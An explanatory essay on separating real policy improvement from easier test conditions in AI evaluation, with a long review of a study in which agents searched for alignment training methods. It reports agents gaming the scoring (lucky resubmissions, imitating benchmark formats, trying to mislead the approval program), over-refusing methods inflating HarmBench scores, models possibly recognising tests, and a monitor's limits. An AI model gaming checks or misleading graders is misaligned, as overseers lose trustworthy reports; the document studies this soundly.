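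Leaked test questions are more serious because the gain may not extend to new problems. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions, with their answers, appeared in the pretraining data. If reinforcement learning makes the model recall those answers 95% of the time instead of 50%, the benchmark score rises by 9 points even if the model, like the robot that memorized 200 mazes, improves only on familiar items. Testing on problems published after the model's training is a good check. In the earlier retests of reasoning models, for example, STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. Yang included 276 recent contest problems, some newer than every model in the study, and reliability rose on this set too. But Yang did not check the test problems against the models' training data.

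A weak baseline can also create a false gain. If a base model scores 60% with a suitable prompt but 45% with the prompt meant for the trained model, a trained score of 65% is a gain of 5 points over the first score or 20 over the second. The base model should therefore get enough tokens and a prompt that suits it. The trained model also needs enough tokens. Yang found that three models trained with long token limits scored below their base models on physics at about 16,000 tokens, but not at the limits used in their training. Yang advises comparing models at or above the training limit and reporting how often each one finishes.

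### Why greater reliability is a real improvement

If a model's pass rate on a problem rises from 5% to 50%, its policy has improved, because the expected reward from the same starting condition is higher. Someone who can check answers automatically could get roughly the same chance of success by sampling the old model 14 times. Most users can't check answers this way, and the old model would give them about 19 wrong answers for every right one, with no indication of which was right.

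Greater reliability on problems the base model can already solve is still a narrower improvement than the ability to solve new ones, and it may come with lower pass rates on rare or difficult problems. The right value of k in pass@k depends on how people will use the model. Pass@1,000 is the relevant measure for a mathematician who plans to generate 1,000 candidate proofs and check each one by computer, while pass@1 is relevant for a chatbot that answers each question once.

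The same formula applies to harmful answers. If safety training reduces how often a model gives them to some request from 1% to 0.1%, a person who asks once is ten times less likely to get one. But someone who asks 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

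## Tests that separate a better policy from easier starting conditions

Two average scores cannot show whether a policy improved or its starting conditions became easier. Further runs can usually distinguish the two, but each test detects only some of the errors described so far. For example, comparing policies on fixed levels doesn't detect memorization, and testing them on new levels doesn't reveal that a researcher kept the luckiest of 20 runs.

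### A record of starts and discarded runs

The evaluator should write down the target distribution before seeing any results, because someone who chooses it afterward can pick one that makes the new policy look good. In the earlier example with short and long prompts, the same new policy was 0.10 better on one mix and 0.14 worse on another.

The record should also list every choice that affected the starts, including the prompts that a filter dropped, the lengths of any hints, all seeds, levels removed as faulty, and runs that crashed or were left out of the report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also recommends three separate sets of questions: two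 to five questions for exploration, about 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. It describes tuning on the questions used for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

A complete log of runs shows how much selection took place. If a paper reports three runs and the log contains 40, a reader can estimate how much luck alone would raise the scores of the best three. But the log doesn't show whether the policy improved, and a researcher can omit runs undetected unless an independent system, such as a scoring server, keeps the log.

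### Both policies on both sets of starts

The most direct test is to run the old and new policies on both the old and new starting conditions. In the first section's example, the old policy scored 0.500 on the old prompts and 0.680 on the new ones, while the new policy scored 0.525 and 0.720. In practice, an evaluator would have to estimate these four scores. The table assumes that each test uses 1,300 prompts and that exactly one of the two policies succeeds on 15% of them.

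| Part of the gain | Calculation | Estimate, in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy effect | 0.525 − 0.500 | 2.5 | ±2.1 |
| Start effect | 0.680 − 0.500 | 18.0 | ±3.7 |
| Interaction | (0.720 − 0.680) − (0.525 − 0.500) | 1.5 | ±3.0 |

The policy effect has the smallest margin of error because both policies face the same prompts, so an unusually easy sample helps both. The start effect has a larger margin because it compares different prompts, and the interaction has a larger margin because it combines the errors of two policy comparisons. These results would show that the starts became easier and that the policy probably improved slightly, but not that the policy improved more on the new prompts than on the old ones.

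Some methods report only two parts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which studies changes in the error of prediction models, measures the change in behavior on the new distribution, so that part includes the interaction. Here, that would attribute 4.0 points to the policy instead of 2.5.

All four scores must come from the same grader, token limit and tools. If neither test matches the target distribution, both policies also have to run on a sample from the target. Even then, the comparison cannot show whether a policy has memorized the starts in the sample.

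### When the two sets barely overlap

If only the old policy's logs remain, an evaluator can still estimate its score on the new starts by weighting each logged result. The weight is w = d₁(s)/d₀(s), the probability of start s in the new distribution divided by its probability in the old one.

Reweighting works badly if the two sets of prompts have little in common. Suppose the log contains 990 short prompts and 10 long ones, while half the new prompts are long. Each long prompt gets a weight of 50 and each short one about 0.5, so ten results determine half the estimate. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is only about 40. If the log had no long prompts, no set of weights could supply the missing information about them.

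For this reason, the shared distribution that Cai and colleagues use, described earlier, gives each start a weight proportional to

d₀(s) · d₁(s) / (d₀(s) + d₁(s)),

which is zero if either set lacks that start. Nobody can count these probabilities for complicated data such as images, so the researchers train a classifier to guess which set each case came from. Cases that it cannot confidently assign get the most weight. If the classifier is almost always right, the sets hardly overlap.

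Using the shared distribution changes what the test measures, though. In the example, 97% of it would be short prompts, so the measured policy effect would reveal very little about long ones.

Running both policies on both tests gives results for all four combinations, but it doesn't make the tests' starting conditions overlap. If the old test has only short prompts and the new test has only long ones, the difference between the policies measures a different ability on each test. The evaluator should report both differences, since neither can replace the other.

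### How many starts a comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a larger population and recommends comparing models question by question. In simplified form, the number of starts needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · v / δ².

Here δ is the gain to be detected and v is the variance of the difference between the policies' results. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ (80% power), z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85.

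When a policy succeeds about half the time, the result of a single trial has a variance of about 0.25. If the two policies are tested on different starts, the variance v of the difference between their results is 0.5, and detecting a 3-percentage-point gain takes 7.85 × 0.5/0.03², or about 4,400 starts per policy. If both are tested on the same starts, the difference is zero whenever both succeed or both fail, so v is roughly the share of starts on which only one succeeds.

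| Share of starts on which the policies disagree | Starts needed to detect a 3-point gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 15% | 1,300 |
| 25% | 2,200 |
| 50% | 4,400 |

Detecting a gain half as large quadruples these numbers. In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions, assuming scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between models. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but those assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number to 727.

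An estimate of 15% disagreement may be too low for single answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks v is close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy, which gives 25% when accuracy is near 50%. Some of this disagreement is random, since a model that solves every prompt half the time will get different results on two attempts for half the prompts. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points to reach significance with separate samples and single answers. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

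These calculations apply to independent starts, and repeated attempts or related questions are not independent. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts in each of 20 mazes, and its pass rates across mazes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 2,000 attempts estimate its average success about as precisely as one attempt in each of 59 mazes. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, a set of 250 math questions each translated into several languages, and three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

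Adding more starts also cannot remove an error that affects all of them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined tests in which a language model grades the answers. In two applications, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Adding data made the problem worse, because the reported interval shrank while this error remained.

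### New seeds, altered starts and unaided runs

Testing on held-out environment seeds detects memorized levels. The evaluator draws new seeds after training, runs both policies on them, and does not use the results to select a checkpoint.

Repeating the old test isn't enough, because a model that happens to suit its questions will keep doing well on them. Wang points out that a training curve on fixed questions has the same problem. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals are wider for the population, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population.

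New seeds from the same generator keep the generator's regularities, such as the coin at the far right of CoinRun levels. To find out whether a policy relies on a regularity, an evaluator has to change the regularity deliberately, as LIBERO-PRO does with the positions of objects. Such tests miss any regularity that nobody thought to change. A lower score may also mean that the altered starts are harder, so it is useful to compare the policy with a second one that learned differently.

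Altered starts can also produce differences by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples of answers from the same model. If a procedure regularly finds a difference between them, it is detecting noise. The method also treats all paraphrases of one question as a unit, since they are not independent.

If training used aids such as hints or difficulty filters, a simpler test is to remove them and count every start. Suppose an old policy runs out of time on 50 of 1,000 tasks and succeeds on 494, while a new one runs out of time on 150 and succeeds on 510. If the software drops the tasks that ran out of time, the success rate appears to rise from 52% to 60%. Across all 1,000 tasks, it rises from 49.4% to 51.0%. The evaluator should keep any aid that users will also have, such as a noise selector inside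 a robot's controller.

### Hard starts and the worst groups

An average can rise while some users get worse results. If a policy gains 4 points on 95% of starts and loses 16 points on the other 5%, its average rises by 3 points. Evaluators can look for such losses by grouping starts by features such as language and type of request. They can also group starts by the old policy's pass rate, using separate attempts for grouping and scoring.

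The group with the lowest score may have scored low only by chance. If 20 groups of 50 starts all have a true pass rate of 50%, the worst will score about 37% on average. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* requires an expert to decide in advance how large a group and how large a change must be to matter. Another check is to retest a suspicious group on new starts.

Testing many groups or models also requires a stricter standard of significance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for these comparisons, reanalyzed a ranking of nine language models. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for the 36 possible pairs.

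Testing for very rare failures requires much larger samples. If a model shows no failures on 200 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

### A frozen policy and equal numbers of tries

A frozen copy of the initial policy can be used to measure how much selection raises a score without any learning. Running the copy on the learner's starts measures whether those starts became easier or harder for the initial policy. The selector can also choose new starts based on the frozen copy's own results. Suppose training success rises from 40% to 70% under a curriculum, and a frozen copy with its own curriculum rises from 40% to 62%. Selection alone can then produce a 22-point gain, so the learner's 30-point gain is weak evidence of learning.

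Comparing the learner with a frozen copy does not rule out memorization. The copy has never trained on the levels, so a learner that had memorized them would also beat it.

A baseline needs as many tries as the new method, including seeds, settings, checkpoints and resubmissions, because extra tries give a method more chances at a lucky result. If two methods are equally good and their scores have the same normal distribution, the best of 150 tries will beat the best of five by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Even with equal tries, a method with more variable scores has an advantage, and the best policy from each method still needs a test on new starting conditions.

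### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

Held-out questions stop being held out once their results influence development, even if nobody reads the questions, because a score alone gives some information about the answers.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a person who knows none of the answers submits 200 random answer sheets. The best sheet will score about 54%. The person can do better by reversing the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, so that each scores slightly better than chance, and then taking the majority answer to each question. This combined sheet will score about 64% on the same test and 50% on new questions.

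Developers do something similar, usually without meaning to, when they build on each change that raises the held-out score. After many such choices, the held-out set has become a development set, so the final result needs to be measured on questions that played no part in those choices.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a NIST program announced in July 2026 tests models on data their developers cannot access. This reduces the risk that test questions enter the training data, but developers could still learn from repeated scores. Fresh questions and limits on submissions address that risk.

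### Testing an alignment claim

Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied many of these safeguards to alignment in an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

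The benchmark score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

An improvement from 0.60 to 0.80 therefore closes 50% of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve at least one benchmark. The winning methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap.

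The trained and untrained models faced the same benchmarks, so an easier mix of questions cannot explain the gains. But each winning method was chosen as the best of 44 to 221, which inflates its score on average. The comparison with human researchers was also uneven, because the agents could try about 150 methods per failure and learn from each result, while the humans could not revise the ideas they submitted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison with humans as direct.

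The held-out benchmarks provide better evidence. The agents never saw these benchmarks or their scores, and the operating system prevented access to the data. Each one tested the same kind of failure as the development benchmarks, but in a different setting, subject area or format. For all ten failures, the method that ranked first on the development benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one.

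Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for two further tests. They note that this made the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice. The first test applied the methods to larger models, where the gains persisted. This required new training, so a single lucky set of weights cannot explain the result. The second used Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios, talks to the tested model and rates its worst behavior from 1 to 10. The trained models did better for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

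Methods with higher benchmark scores did not always do better in the audit. For deception, where lower ratings are better, the untrained model received 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in its data, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. The top methods may have overfitted the development benchmarks, or the models may have been near the limit of what such short training could achieve. The audit covered only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

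For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a model with substantial room to improve. This suits a study of how to repair failures, but it gives the training methods a favorable starting condition, so the gains are not an estimate of the benefit for a typical model.

### What the capability checks and the monitor could miss

Safety training can make a model less useful, so the study rejected methods that clearly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. Each test had 200 to 300 questions, so a method could still pass if it lowered a score by less than about 11 to 13 points.

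Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. A paired comparison on the same 200 prompts would be more sensitive. If the models' results differed on 15–25% of prompts, a change of about 5 to 7 points would be statistically significant.

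To claim that the new model lost nothing important, an evaluator has to show that any loss is small. The evaluator could decide in advance that a 3-point loss is acceptable and approve the model only if the entire 95% interval for its change lies above −3 points. If the old and new models get different results on 15% of prompts, a test with about 1,300 prompts would approve a new model with the same true success rate 80% of the time.

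The study also shows why capability checks should include harmless requests. A test with only harmful requests would favor a model that refuses almost everything. In an experiment on disguised harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too much closed 80.1% of the gap on the HarmBench benchmark, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed the refusal check. On another benchmark, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%.

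Agents can also optimize a model until it barely passes such a check. In a separate week-long experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model, the winning method passed the refusal check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. With more than 200 submissions, such a narrow pass may be partly luck, so the check should be repeated on new conversations. This experiment used Petri to score every submission, so Petri was no longer an independent test of the result.

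To look for cheating, the researchers had language models review the records of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score. Others imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the program that approved methods. One lucky resubmission reached the top three in its ranking, but none of the 39 became a reported winner.

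The count depends on what the monitor could recognize. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Adding records with known cheating would show what share the monitor finds. Even a perfect monitor would not remove the bias that comes from choosing the best of 150 honest attempts.

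Anthropic also lists failures the study could not measure because they are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The researchers did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further reinforcement learning. The benchmarks had about 200 examples on average, too few to show that a failure is rare enough for a model with millions of users.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In that case, being tested is part of the starting conditions, and every benchmark and audit may share that condition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any signs that a model recognizes a test, but cautions that a model may do so even if its output doesn't mention it.

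### Patterns shared by training and test data

An out-of-distribution test uses different data from training, but both datasets may still contain the pattern that a policy has learned to exploit. For example, in Chen and colleagues' study, one team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the researchers tested its winning method on three others.

| Prompt-injection benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
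|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection, used for development | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent, the study's held-out benchmark | 69.4% |

If InjecAgent had been the only test, the method would have seemed to generalize almost perfectly to a benchmark from a different source that tests agents that use tools. The two Tensor Trust results show that the improvement was much narrower. Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent may share some feature that Tensor Trust lacks, but the experiment does not identify it.

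Other held-out tests in the study were closer to the development data. The held-out power-seeking benchmark used unseen games from a collection that also supplied development games, and the privacy one used a separate part of a development benchmark. Petri generates new scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. If it tends to write certain kinds of scenarios or overlook certain kinds of harm, all the audits may share that weakness.

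An evaluator can detect a pattern shared across benchmarks only under starting conditions where the intended behavior and the shortcut lead to different actions, as with CoinRun's moved coin. For example, if several benchmarks all disguise harmful requests as role-play, a model could pass them by learning to refuse any role-play request instead of judging whether the request is harmful. Harmless role-play and undisguised harmful requests would expose this shortcut, because the model would refuse the first and might comply with the second.
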